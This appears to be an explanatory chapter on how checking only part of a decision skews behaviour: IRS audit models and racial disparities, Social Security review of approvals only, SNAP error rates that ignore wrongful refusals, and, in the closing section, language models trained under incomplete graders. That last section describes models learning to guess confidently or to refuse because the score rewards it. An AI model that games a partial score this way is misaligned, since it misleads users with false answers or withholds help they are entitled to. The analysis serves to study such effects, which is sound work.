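Taxpayers who know that a tax agency checks only some lines of a return can move their errors to the others. The agency's own behaviour also depends on what it checks, because it can use the results of past audits to train the models that select returns for audit. But ordinary audits cover only returns that the agency already suspected, so its records have selective labels, as a court's do. Unlike an insurer's model, an audit selection model also determines which cases anyone inspects.

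The IRS also audits some returns chosen at random, including many that look honest, a remedy that courts lack. These random audits are expensive and unpopular, and the IRS has cut their number by about 90 percent since 2001.

### How the IRS scores returns

The IRS has used statistical models in audit selection since the 1970s. One of them, the Discriminant Function (DIF), estimates how likely an audit is to change a taxpayer's bill significantly, and a higher score makes an audit more likely. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the DIF as a modified linear discriminant analysis, a method that here uses a weighted sum of items from each return to separate returns with a significant error from those without one. Simple rules and whistleblower tips also lead to audits.

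A separate programme, the Dependent Database, selects most of the audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). This credit supports low- and middle-income workers and is refundable, so the government pays it even if the claimant owes no tax. The programme combines rules with risk scores and picks returns without human review.

Ordinary audits would be poor training data for these models because they cover suspicious returns and most examine only a few items. An auditor who checks whether a child really lives with the claimant may never discover that the claimant also hid business income, so the audit record would list no error in that income.

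The IRS can also count a missing reply as an error. It conducts about 70 percent of its audits by mail and generally disallows the item in question if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of mail audits of EITC claimants. In up to 75 percent of them, the IRS found the claimant non-compliant because the letter never arrived, nobody answered it or the answer was insufficient. Suppose two groups of claimants are equally likely to be eligible, but 80 percent of one group reply and only 40 percent of the other. A model trained on these audits would rate the second group as much riskier, and the IRS would send it more letters.

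The IRS therefore trains DIF on random audits from its National Research Program. The programme sorts returns into groups by characteristics such as income and credits claimed, then draws some at random from each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line. The IRS weights the results to represent all taxpayers. It also uses them to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time.

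### What random audits cost

The IRS wasted more of its enforcement audits after it stopped auditing returns at random. It ran no random audits for more than a decade after examining returns for 1988. The earlier programme had ended amid cost overruns and complaints that it was intrusive, according to Laffie's *National Research Program*. In 2003, GAO reported that the information the IRS used to find errors had gone out of date, and that a large and growing number of its enforcement audits fell on taxpayers who had complied.

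The new programme began with returns for 2001. The IRS had hoped to handle many of them without meeting the taxpayer, but examiners selected nearly 90 percent for face-to-face audits. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives approximate sample sizes since then.

| Tax year | Random audits | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First sample |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year | The IRS began combining three years of results |
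| 2016 | 3,400 | Cut to save money during a redesign |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | New minimum sample size |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half chosen by the old method, half with AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 | Cut because of the pandemic backlog |
| 2021 | 4,000 | All chosen with AI |

The IRS attributes the long-term reduction in its sample to declining resources, and officials told GAO that they expect to stay at about 4,000 returns. With the same sampling method, a cut from 14,200 to 4,000 makes the margin of error nearly twice as wide. The loss of precision is greater for some groups. The sample used to include more than 2,500 EITC returns and now includes fewer than 500 a year.

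The smaller sample does spare honest people a line-by-line audit, which takes up their time and can be stressful even if they have done nothing to prompt it.

Random audits also miss some evasion, because some examiners find less than others. The IRS estimates what its best examiners would have found and adjusts the totals to match. For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreported from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The method can't account for evasion that every examiner misses. In a pilot, the IRS gave the returns of people with incomes above $30 million to both its usual examiners and specialists in wealthy taxpayers, and the two groups generally identified different potential problems. A model trained on random audits may therefore underestimate evasion by the rich.

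### Predicting an error or its size

An accurate model can still send auditors to the wrong people if it predicts the wrong quantity. Black and colleagues tested this with about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained some models to predict whether a return understated tax by more than 200 dollars, and others to predict the amount. They then simulated auditing at the average rate for those years, 0.644 percent, by choosing the taxpayers with the highest predictions.

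Suppose the IRS can audit 100 returns. It can choose low earners who each have a 95 percent chance of owing another 1,000 dollars, or high earners who each have a 50 percent chance of owing another 20,000. A model that predicts whether a return contains an error would select the low earners. About five audits would find nothing, and the rest would find about 95,000 dollars in total. If the model instead predicts how much more is owed, it would select the high earners. About half the audits would then find nothing, but the total found would be about a million dollars.

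The simulations with real returns had similar results. The table compares a traditional discriminant analysis with two random forests, more flexible models that average the predictions of many decision trees.

| Model | Audits finding no significant error | Underreported tax found per year | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis, predicting errors | 12.8% | $6.07 billion | $0.21 billion |
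| Random forest, predicting errors | 3.5% | $3.05 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest, predicting amounts | 23.3% | $10.22 billion | $0.50 billion |

The random forest that predicted errors was the best of the three at its task but found the least money. It selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes and nobody in the top fifth, although random audits show that both the rate and the size of underreporting are highest at the top. Black and colleagues suggest that errors by high earners are harder to predict, so a model that selects near-certain errors misses them. When the model predicted amounts instead, audit rates rose with income across almost the entire range.

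Correcting the first random forest for fairness worked less well than changing its target. Black and colleagues required it to audit higher earners at least as often as lower earners. This reduced detected tax by only 50 million dollars, but the total was still only about 3 billion. Two standard fairness constraints from computer science reduced detected tax to less than 1 billion.

A tight budget pushes audits back towards people with low incomes. In-person audits of high earners can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. Black and colleagues estimate that the IRS spent about $125 million a year on the audits themselves, a quarter of what the audits chosen by the amount-predicting model would cost. When they limited spending to $125 million and chose returns by predicted tax per dollar of audit cost, the simulated audits found far more money but fell almost exclusively on lower-income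 taxpayers. The simulated yield of cheap audits is probably too high, because the simulation combines the cost of ordinary audits, many of them done by mail, with the errors that examiners found by going through returns almost line by line.

### Race and the Earned Income Tax Credit

In 2014, the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than anyone except people with incomes near a million dollars. When Black and colleagues simulated audits, discriminant analysis didn't produce this pattern, so they suspected that other policy choices were responsible. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues examined one such choice, the focus on refundable credits, in their 2024 study of how audit rates differ by race, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*.

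The IRS doesn't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates two ways, one that should understate it and one that should overstate it.

Suppose the IRS audits 3 percent of Black taxpayers and 1 percent of others. Based on names and addresses, each person in one group of 1,000 has an 80 percent chance of being Black, and each person in a second group of 1,000 has a 20 percent chance. If these probabilities are right, the IRS audits 26 people in the first group and 14 in the second. One method counts each person as partly Black and partly not, in proportion to the probability. The resulting estimates are 2.36 percent for Black taxpayers and 1.64 percent for others, a gap of 0.72 points instead of 2.

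The other method draws a straight line through the two groups. The audit rate rises by 1.2 points as the probability rises by 60 points, which implies the correct gap of 2 points. But the line exaggerates the gap if people in mostly Black neighbourhoods face more audits whatever their own race, for instance because they are poorer. To check that the true gap should lie between the two estimates, Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race.

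Across 148 million returns for 2014, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the earned income tax credit, and the IRS audits claimants more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Between 70 and 73 percent came from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants, although other reasonable ways of dividing the gap put that share from 32 to 83 percent.

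The selection software did not use race, but the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts. Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to simulate what would happen if the IRS audited the same number of claimants but chose them differently. The table uses the method that tends to understate the racial gap in audit rates.

| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
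|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax reverses the gap. The claimants who underreport the most tend to own businesses and hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit. Few of them are Black. Credit overclaims more often involve a child who doesn't qualify, for example because the child lived elsewhere for most of the year. Black claimants make this error more often. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because an unmarried partner often can't claim a child they help support.

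The target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits, it would audit Black claimants at a rate about 1.1 percentage points higher than others, but the actual difference is nearly 2 points. Prediction errors probably explain some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check family relationships, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's name.

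The IRS keeps its selection methods secret, so the evidence about its target is indirect. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who aren't eligible for refundable credits, and the simulation with that target came close to reproducing the actual gap. The focus also has political origins in a 1997 agreement between House Republicans and the Clinton administration to preserve funding for the EITC in exchange for stricter enforcement. The credit's improper payment rate is also high, and it rose from 24 percent in 2020 to 32 percent in 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*.

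Pursuing all underreported tax would cost more per audit. Examining an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, versus $23 for other EITC returns. If the IRS did the same number of EITC audits, its spending on them would rise nearly tenfold. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of trained examiners would have to do fewer audits, at least at first.

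### The agency's response

The study came out of a 2021 executive order that required federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2023). Democratic lawmakers then pressed the IRS to spend some of its new funding on the problem (University of Chicago Law School, *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push*). In 2023, the IRS said it planned to study whether it could check more business income and deductions by mail, which would make it cheaper to pursue the largest errors. A drawback of mail audits is that people who don't reply may still have filed an honest return.

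The IRS has since lost many of the people who would do this work. Its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as it shed thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. If Black and colleagues are right about budgets, the cuts will make cheap audits of low earners more attractive unless the IRS protects its more complex work.

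Total tax receipts nevertheless reached a record $5.3 trillion that year, according to *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell* (Cohn, 2026). Receipts rise with wages and prices, so the record doesn't show that taxpayers were as honest as before. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS now uses AI for hundreds of purposes and hasn't yet assessed the risks of some of them.

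### Audits that raise money and measure evasion

Henderson and colleagues wanted the same audits to raise revenue and give an accurate picture of all taxpayers. Their method, adaptive bin sampling, starts with a model that predicts how much tax each return understates. The agency may automatically audit a few returns with the highest predictions. It converts the predictions for the rest into scores, with a setting that controls how strongly the scores favour high-risk returns, and groups returns with similar scores into bins. To choose each return, it picks a bin at random, favouring bins with higher scores, and then picks a return at random from that bin. Every return has some chance of an audit, and the agency knows that chance.

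The agency knows each return's chance of being audited, so it can correct for its selection by weighting the audited returns. A return with a one-in-ninety chance of an audit counts ninety times. After the audits, the agency estimates total underreporting and retrains the model.

In an invented example, 100 high-risk returns understate tax by an average of 5,000 dollars each, and 900 low-risk returns by an average of 200, for a true total of 680,000 dollars. The agency audits 50 high-risk returns and 10 low-risk ones and finds 252,000 dollars. Treating these 60 returns as typical of all 1,000 would put the total at 4.2 million dollars. Counting each audited high-risk return twice and each audited low-risk return 90 times gives the correct 680,000. Auditing 60 high-risk returns would have found 300,000 dollars, so the agency gives up 48,000 dollars to learn about the low-risk group.

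The correction is sensitive to chance, though. If one of the ten low-risk returns understated tax by 5,000 dollars instead of 200, the estimate would rise by 432,000 dollars.

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on random audits of returns from 2006 to 2014, treating the audited returns as the whole population. After two initial years of random selection, each method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

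| Selection method | Underreported tax found | Bias in estimated total | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits finding no significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with about a tenth chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
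| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling found about 5 percent less tax than choosing only the highest predictions, a difference within the margin of error. Random selection found about 70 percent less, and a separate programme of random audits gives up that much revenue per audit.

The new method's estimate is unreliable in any one year, with a standard deviation of 31 percent, about twice that of random sampling. When bias and variation are combined, the estimate based on the highest predictions was typically wrong by about 19 percent, and adding some random choices reduced this error to about 10 percent. An agency that needed a single year's figure might reasonably prefer the biased estimate. However, more audits would make the unbiased estimate steadier but might not remove the bias from the other, and the agency would need random audits to measure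 that bias. Federal guidelines have also called for unbiased estimates of improper payments.

Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax, even though a learner that never explores can get stuck. Henderson and colleagues think the returns were varied enough, and the predictions poor enough, that the audits included many ordinary returns by accident. They warn that this may not happen with a larger population.

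### A success rate based only on audited returns

The IRS has since redesigned its random audits with somewhat similar aims. It now uses AI to group returns by how much they might reveal about new kinds of error, and draws 1,500 at random from these groups. Another 2,500 come from returns more likely to produce a large change in tax. Officials told GAO they would judge the new method partly by how many audits find nothing and by the average change in tax. GAO criticized the IRS for adopting the method without targets or a plan to evaluate it.

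Both measures cover only the returns the IRS audits. They can help it avoid auditing honest people, but a representative sample of taxpayers should include many honest people. The measures can also hide a poor choice of target. In Elzayn and colleagues' simulations, about 90 percent of audits found some underreporting whether the model targeted overclaimed credits or all underreported tax. The average underreported amount was $5,952 with the first target and $10,164 with the second.

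An agency's audit success rate can improve while total evasion grows. Suppose false credit claims cost a government 100 million dollars a year and hidden business income costs it 400 million. The tax agency divides its audits equally between the two and finds errors in 90 percent of the credit audits and 60 percent of the business audits, for a success rate of 75 percent. It then moves all its auditors to credits, and its success rate rises to 90 percent. Losses from false claims fall to 80 million dollars, but business owners realize that nobody is checking them, and losses from hidden income rise to 500 million. The government now loses 580 million dollars a year instead of 500 million, and the agency's audits don't detect the increase. Auditing a random sample of all returns would eventually reveal it, but with a small sample that could take years.

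## Benefit agencies checked mainly for paying too much

Rules for health insurers mostly guard against wrongful refusals, but overseers of public benefit programmes often check the payments an agency approves and give much less attention to the people it turns away. An agency can then satisfy its overseers by refusing doubtful claims, including some from people who qualify. In American disability insurance and food aid, fewer people got benefits after the government tightened its checks on payments, but other changes at the same time could also explain the declines.

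### Half of all approvals, reviewed before payment

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits to people whose health prevents them from working. State agencies make the initial decisions, and SSA covers their operating costs, so a state gains little financially by refusing a claim.

By law, the Social Security Administration must review at least half of the states' approvals before any money goes out. Congress introduced this requirement for disability insurance in 1980 and later extended it to adults who claim Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for disabled people with low incomes. The table's fiscal 2024 figures come from the agency's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*.

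| Stage | Claims |
|---|---|
| States approved | 691,173 |
| SSA reviewed before payment | 354,496 |
| SSA returned to the state for correction | 14,616 |
| SSA expects to become denials | 5,707 |
| SSA expects to remain denials after appeals | 3,143 |

SSA estimates that the year's reviews, which also covered a few thousand decisions to continue existing benefits, will save $919 million in the long run and cost $74 million. The savings come to about $290,000 for each claim that stays refused, so SSA can afford to read more than a hundred files to find one such claim.

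This calculation counts only federal money. If reviewers found that a state had wrongly denied someone benefits, paying that person would count as a loss. An official who wanted reviews to save as much as possible would therefore never check a denial.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) does review some denials. According to its *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), a predictive model selects denials that are likely to be wrong, and states must correct any errors that reviewers find. These reviews are discretionary, and the errors don't count against a state's accuracy score. But that score comes from a separate sample, which SSA describes as representative of all the cases states decide, so a state can't ignore its denials completely.

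*FY2024 Allowance Rates* (2024), from NOSSCR, an organisation of claimants' representatives, reports that states approved 38.3 percent of initial claims in fiscal 2024. Combined with SSA's count of initial approvals, that rate implies about a million initial denials, although the two sources may not cover exactly the same claims. SSA would have to review about 500,000 denials a year to check them at the same rate as approvals.

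The review gives state examiners only a weak reason to prefer denial on most claims, because SSA sends back about two of every hundred approvals. The reason is stronger for borderline claims, because SSA also uses a predictive model to pick the approvals most likely to be wrong. An examiner who wants to avoid extra work can deny those claims instead. Denial therefore meets the condition for substitution that an unreviewed output must do nearly the same job as the reviewed one.

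The reviews used to be less precise. GAO's *Social Security* (1990) found that they had corrected only about 10.5 percent of wrongful approvals in 1988, and that SSA could have saved more by concentrating on error-prone cases. A year later, GAO's *Social Security* (1991) reported that the quality of state decisions had declined, particularly for denials. Examiners may have taken more care over the decisions that SSA was more likely to check, or overworked examiners may have refused claims before collecting all the medical evidence.

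The Social Security Advisory Board's *Charting the Future of Social Security's Disability Programs* (2001) warned that "subtle messages" from quality reviews, including the choice of which decisions to review, could influence who gets benefits. The Board, an independent body, had met thousands of the programme's employees, but it did not estimate how many decisions such messages had changed.

### Judges who approved too many claims

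SSA once reviewed approvals much more forcefully. If a state refuses a disability claim, the applicant can eventually appeal to an administrative law judge, who works for SSA but is supposed to decide independently. In the late 1970s, states were refusing a growing share of claims, and judges were approving more of those that reached them. Congress responded in 1980 with the Bellmon Amendment, which ordered the government to review judges' "decisions" on its own initiative, not just approvals.

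The Social Security Administration (SSA) began with a study of 3,600 cases, which it described to Congress in *The Bellmon Report*. Judges had approved 64 percent of the cases. SSA's Appeals Council, which hears appeals against judges' decisions, decided the same cases again without knowing the original outcomes and approved 48 percent. It would have refused 37 percent of the claims that judges approved and approved 21 percent of those they refused. That is about 850 disputed approvals and 270 disputed denials, so reviewing only approvals would have missed about a quarter of the disagreements.

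The Council's disagreements don't prove that the judges were wrong, because reviewers who never meet the claimant may find the case less convincing. In a smaller experiment, SSA removed all information about the claimant's appearance at the hearing and gave the files to other judges, who approved 46 percent of the cases, compared with more than 60 percent originally.

The Council disagreed more often with approvals by judges who approved an unusually large share of claims, so SSA chose which judges to review by their approval rates. The judges' association later sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the programme in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984). From October 1981, the Council was to check every approval by judges who approved at least 70 percent of their claims. This put 106 judges, about 13 percent of the total, under review.

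At first, judges could leave the programme if the Council acted to correct no more than 5 percent of their approvals for three months in a row. SSA planned counselling sessions for judges with high error rates but never held them. It also warned these judges of "other steps" if they did not improve, which judges understood to include dismissal.

A judge could reach the 5 percent target by making better decisions or by refusing every doubtful claim. Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and approves 80, and the Council would object to 12 of those approvals, or 15 percent. The judge then starts refusing the 20 claims that look weakest. The Council would have objected to approving ten of them, but the other ten are valid. The Council now objects to only 2 of 60 approvals, about 3 percent, and the judge leaves the programme. The judge has wrongly denied benefits to ten people, but the score doesn't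 count those errors because it covers only approvals.

SSA later found that the gap in correction rates between the targeted judges and a national random sample had narrowed, which suggested that decisions were improving. The gap would also have narrowed if those judges had denied doubtful claims.

Louis Hays, who ran the programme, defended the focus on approvals by arguing that claimants already asked the Council to review many denials, that the Council seldom agreed, and that SSA had limited staff. But an SSA working group had concluded in August 1980 that the review should include at least some denials to avoid biased decisions. According to GAO's *Social Security's Bellmon Reviews* (1989), Hays had a performance goal of reducing judges' approval rates. He told the court that the goal was better decisions, which might lead to fewer approvals.

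### How much of the fall came from the review

Judges' approval rate fell by 7.3 percentage points in the two years after the review began, then gradually recovered.

| Fiscal year | Claims judges approved | The review |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 61.8% | Last year before it began |
| 1982 | 57.6% | Began in October 1981 |
| 1983 | 54.5% | Targeted individual judges |
| 1984 | 56.9% | Targeting ended in June |
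| 1985 | 58.3% | Random sample |
| 1986 | 61.5% | Random sample |
| 1987 | 60.4% | Random sample |
| 1988 | 63.5% | Random sample |

GAO said it did not know whether the review had caused the changes. Congress had altered the disability programme during the same period, and approval rates also depend on the economy, the medical criteria and how many claims the states refuse.

The targeted judges could not plausibly have caused the whole fall. Suppose they decided 13 percent of all cases and approved 80 percent of them, which means that other judges approved about 59 percent. If the targeted judges had come down to that rate, the national rate would have fallen by 2.7 points, a little over a third of the actual drop. To account for all of it, they would have had to cut their approval rate from 80 percent to about 24. Under these assumptions, most of the fall must have come from judges whom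 SSA had not targeted. Some of them may have refused more claims to avoid attention, but they may also have been responding to changes in the law or in their cases.

The timing is only weak evidence that the review contributed to the fall in approvals. In April 1982, SSA stopped choosing judges for review by their approval rates and began using the Council's correction rates, yet approvals kept falling the following year. They began to recover in fiscal 1984, although SSA continued targeting judges for nearly nine months of that year.

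Comparing judges just above the 70 percent cut-off in 1981 with those just below it would be more informative than looking only at how the targeted judges changed. Looking only at the targeted judges would exaggerate the review's effect, because some of them probably passed 70 percent by chance, having got strong cases that year, and their rates would have fallen without any review.

The court found that SSA's preoccupation with approval rates could reasonably have made judges feel pressured to approve fewer claims. One judge testified to practising "defensive adjudication". There was no evidence that any judge had consciously given in, but the court thought that in close cases the pressure "may have influenced some outcomes". It based this on common sense, so the ruling is better evidence of the incentive than of its effect. The court still ruled for SSA, largely because the agency had already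 stopped targeting individual judges.

SSA replaced the targeted review with a random sample of approvals and a small sample of denials that nobody had appealed. GAO followed 5,860 of the approvals that the Council reviewed in fiscal 1985. The Council reversed 231 and sent 298 back to judges, but 434 of these 529 people eventually got benefits, some through new applications. Courts upheld only 12 of the 136 Council reversals that claimants challenged. If judges did refuse claims to avoid the Council's objections, many of the people they refused may well have been eligible.

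GAO estimated that the sample cost SSA 2.4 million dollars and saved 6.2 million, because the few people it kept off benefits would have received large sums over their lifetimes. It delayed payment to most of the others by about a month. Those whose approvals the Council rejected waited between 10 and 43 months.

### An error rate that leaves out refusals

Food aid has a similar imbalance, but the check applies to states' payment records instead of individual judges. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people with low incomes buy food. States run it, and the federal government has always paid for the benefits. Every month, reviewers check a sample of households that receive SNAP to estimate how much the state overpaid and underpaid. The payment error rate is the sum of the two as a share of all benefits.

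The national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026). Overpayments accounted for 9.28 percentage points and underpayments for 1.33, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*. Most overpayments go to households that qualify for SNAP but receive too much.

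A state can lower its payment error rate by refusing benefits to eligible people, because the reviewers sample only households that receive benefits. Underpayments count as errors, so if a family should get 300 dollars and the state pays 100, the state has made a 200-dollar error. If the state wrongly pays the family nothing, the rate doesn't change. USDA tracks wrongful refusals and terminations separately, in the Case and Procedural Error Rate, but states face no comparable penalty for them.

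Suppose a state pays 1,000 households 200 dollars each a month. It pays 800 of them correctly. The other 200 have irregular earnings, and the state overpays each of them by 100 dollars, for an error rate of 10 percent. The state then demands extra proof of income, and half of the households with irregular earnings lose their benefits because they don't provide it in time. Errors fall to 10,000 dollars out of 180,000, or 5.6 percent, but the 100 households that were cut off were each still entitled to 100 dollars a month.

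The state could instead have checked those 100 households' earnings and corrected their benefits. That would have cut the error rate to 5.3 percent, and everyone would have kept the aid they were due. However, this takes trained staff, while closing a case over a missing document takes very little work.

Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky criticized a similar imbalance in cash aid in *Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy* (1983). Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was then the main cash benefit for poor families, and the federal government pressed states to reduce overpayments. Brodkin and Lipsky argued that this pressure encouraged welfare offices to ask for more paperwork and made it harder for eligible families to get help. An office can close a case over a missing document without deciding whether the family qualifies, much as an insurer can dismiss a request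 without judging medical need.

Such closures are common in food aid. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* summarizes research by Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East, who examined about a decade of records from one state. The state refused 35 percent of new applications for procedural reasons, almost as many as it approved. It also ended benefits for procedural reasons in 32 percent of cases up for renewal.

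Some of these people may have stopped responding because they had found work and no longer qualified. But people without any earnings lost benefits this way just as often, and most of them were probably still eligible. The state refused 65 percent of cases with work requirements in force and 60 percent without them, and procedural refusals accounted for the entire difference. This suggests that paperwork keeps people out of the programme, but it doesn't show that states add paperwork to lower their error rates.

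### States must start paying for food aid

A law that Congress passed in July 2025 has made the error rate far more important to states. From October 2027, most states will have to pay a share of SNAP benefit costs that depends on their error rate in fiscal 2025 or 2026. States have never had to pay part of these costs before, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026). The table shows where states stand based on their 2025 rates, using Bergh and Rosenbaum's count.

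| Error rate in fiscal 2025 | Share of benefits the state would pay | States |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to just under 13.33% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | None for the first year | 6, plus the District of Columbia |

States would pay about 9 billion dollars in the first year. The state in the example above would have paid 15 percent of its benefits at its original error rate and nothing after the 100 households dropped out. It would also have paid nothing if it had corrected their benefits, so the law rewards a state equally for paying households correctly and for excluding them.

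The delay for states with the highest error rates gives some states an incentive to make more errors. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33 percent to 6.86 percent in a year and may now owe roughly 100 million dollars. New York's 13.18 percent would cost it about 1.15 billion dollars. According to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026), a state whose 2026 rate is at least 13.34 percent could put off paying until fiscal 2030. Slightly more errors could therefore delay New York's payment by two years.

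By July 2026, more than 4.5 million people had left SNAP since the law passed. Bergh and Rosenbaum say some states tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible people to get benefits. They work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that wants Congress to repeal the cost sharing. The law also cut food aid in other ways, so we can't tell from the fall in participation how many people left because states were worried about their error rates.

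States also tried to make their payments more accurate. In a survey that OPB describes, most state agencies said they were already analysing the root causes of their errors, and many planned to assign more staff to the problem. But new staff often need at least a year of training. In October 2026 the federal government also cut its share of states' administrative costs from 50 to 25 percent, so states have less money for careful checking as errors become more expensive.

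Little can be learned from the 2025 error rates about how states responded to the law, because it passed with less than a quarter of that fiscal year left. The National Governors Association's *NGA Statement on SNAP Payment Error Rates Data* (2026) says that states began their coordinated efforts to reduce errors only afterwards. The 2026 rates will be more useful if researchers compare them with procedural refusals and the separate measure of wrongful refusals. If states excluded eligible people to avoid the charge, both kinds of refusal should have risen most in the states that stood to save the most. South Dakota, for example, had an error rate of 2.47 percent and little reason to change, while Pennsylvania faced a bill of about 410 million dollars. The comparison should cover people whom the new work requirements don't affect, such as those who were already exempt.

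### Who appeals a refusal

The main defence of checking approvals more closely than refusals is that an overpayment costs the public money but gives the recipient little reason to complain. A person who is refused benefits knows about the decision and can appeal. Checking payments can also protect recipients, because households usually have to repay SNAP overpayments even if the state made the mistake. State mistakes accounted for more than half of the money overpaid in fiscal 2023.

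This defence works only if most people with valid claims appeal when an agency refuses them. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, about 36 percent of disability applicants appealed an initial refusal in the early 2000s. That is roughly three times the share of denials that patients and doctors appealed in Medicare Advantage in 2024, but almost two-thirds of refusals still went unchallenged.

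At the 2024 approval rate, states would approve about 38 of every 100 applicants and refuse 62. If 36 percent of those refused appealed, about 22 people would challenge the decision and 40 would not. Many of the 40 may have recovered or never qualified, but if only one in twenty had a valid claim, two wrongful refusals would go uncorrected because no one appealed them. SSA expects its reviews to turn 1.6 percent of the approvals they cover into denials, which would be fewer than one of the 38 even if it reviewed them all.

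Judges decided 66 percent of cases in the claimant's favour in 2000, according to the Social Security Advisory Board. But as with insurers' denials, success rates on appeal can't show how many of the 40 had valid claims. In the lawsuit over the Bellmon review, the judges' association presented evidence of significant problems with denials that nobody had appealed. SSA had not considered that evidence when it decided to review only approvals.

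Appeals are even less suited to the procedural refusals common in SNAP. If a family misses its interview, the agency may be able to defend the refusal even though the family qualifies for aid. The family can apply again, but it goes without benefits in the meantime, and the agency spends more to enroll it again than a renewal would have cost.

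## Language models graded on one part of what they produce

A state can lower its food-aid error rate by turning people away, because the rate doesn't count wrongful refusals. Language model developers face a similar problem when their training score covers only part of what a model writes. They can train two copies of the same model under different scores and compare the results, which nobody can do with a state. OpenAI has published such a comparison for model refusals.

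### How a score changes a model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then adjust its behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The grader may be a set of tests, another language model with written instructions, or a reward model trained to predict which replies human raters prefer.

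Suppose a model answers a hard question half the time and otherwise writes "I don't know". Its answers are right 20 percent of the time. The grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so an answer earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. In a simple form of training, each round multiplies the odds of answering by e raised to the difference between these averages, or about 1.22. After 20 rounds, the model answers 98 percent of the time, and its answers are still right only 20 percent of the time. If the grader also deducts a point for each wrong answer, an answer earns −0.6 points on average, and after 20 rounds the model almost never answers the question.

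The insurer's model that learned to copy clinicians' corrections did not change its wrongful partial approvals. Training a model to raise a score, by contrast, can make an ungraded fault more common. The increase may be small, because training may not go as far as the theorem on incomplete scores assumes.

Developers can also train a model to imitate example replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This training doesn't use a grader's score, but developers often use a grader to choose the examples.

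### Guessing when the answer is unknown

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Such plausible false statements are called hallucinations.

Under the usual scoring, even a blind guess at a birthday is worth making. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and suppose that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs λ points. Then

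expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × λ.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the expected score for answering is p, the chance of being right, so answering beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Abstaining is better only if the penalty λ is greater than p/(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score with no penalty | Penalty above which abstaining wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
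| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 9 |

A tiny penalty is enough to deter blind guesses, but deterring answers that are probably right takes a large one.

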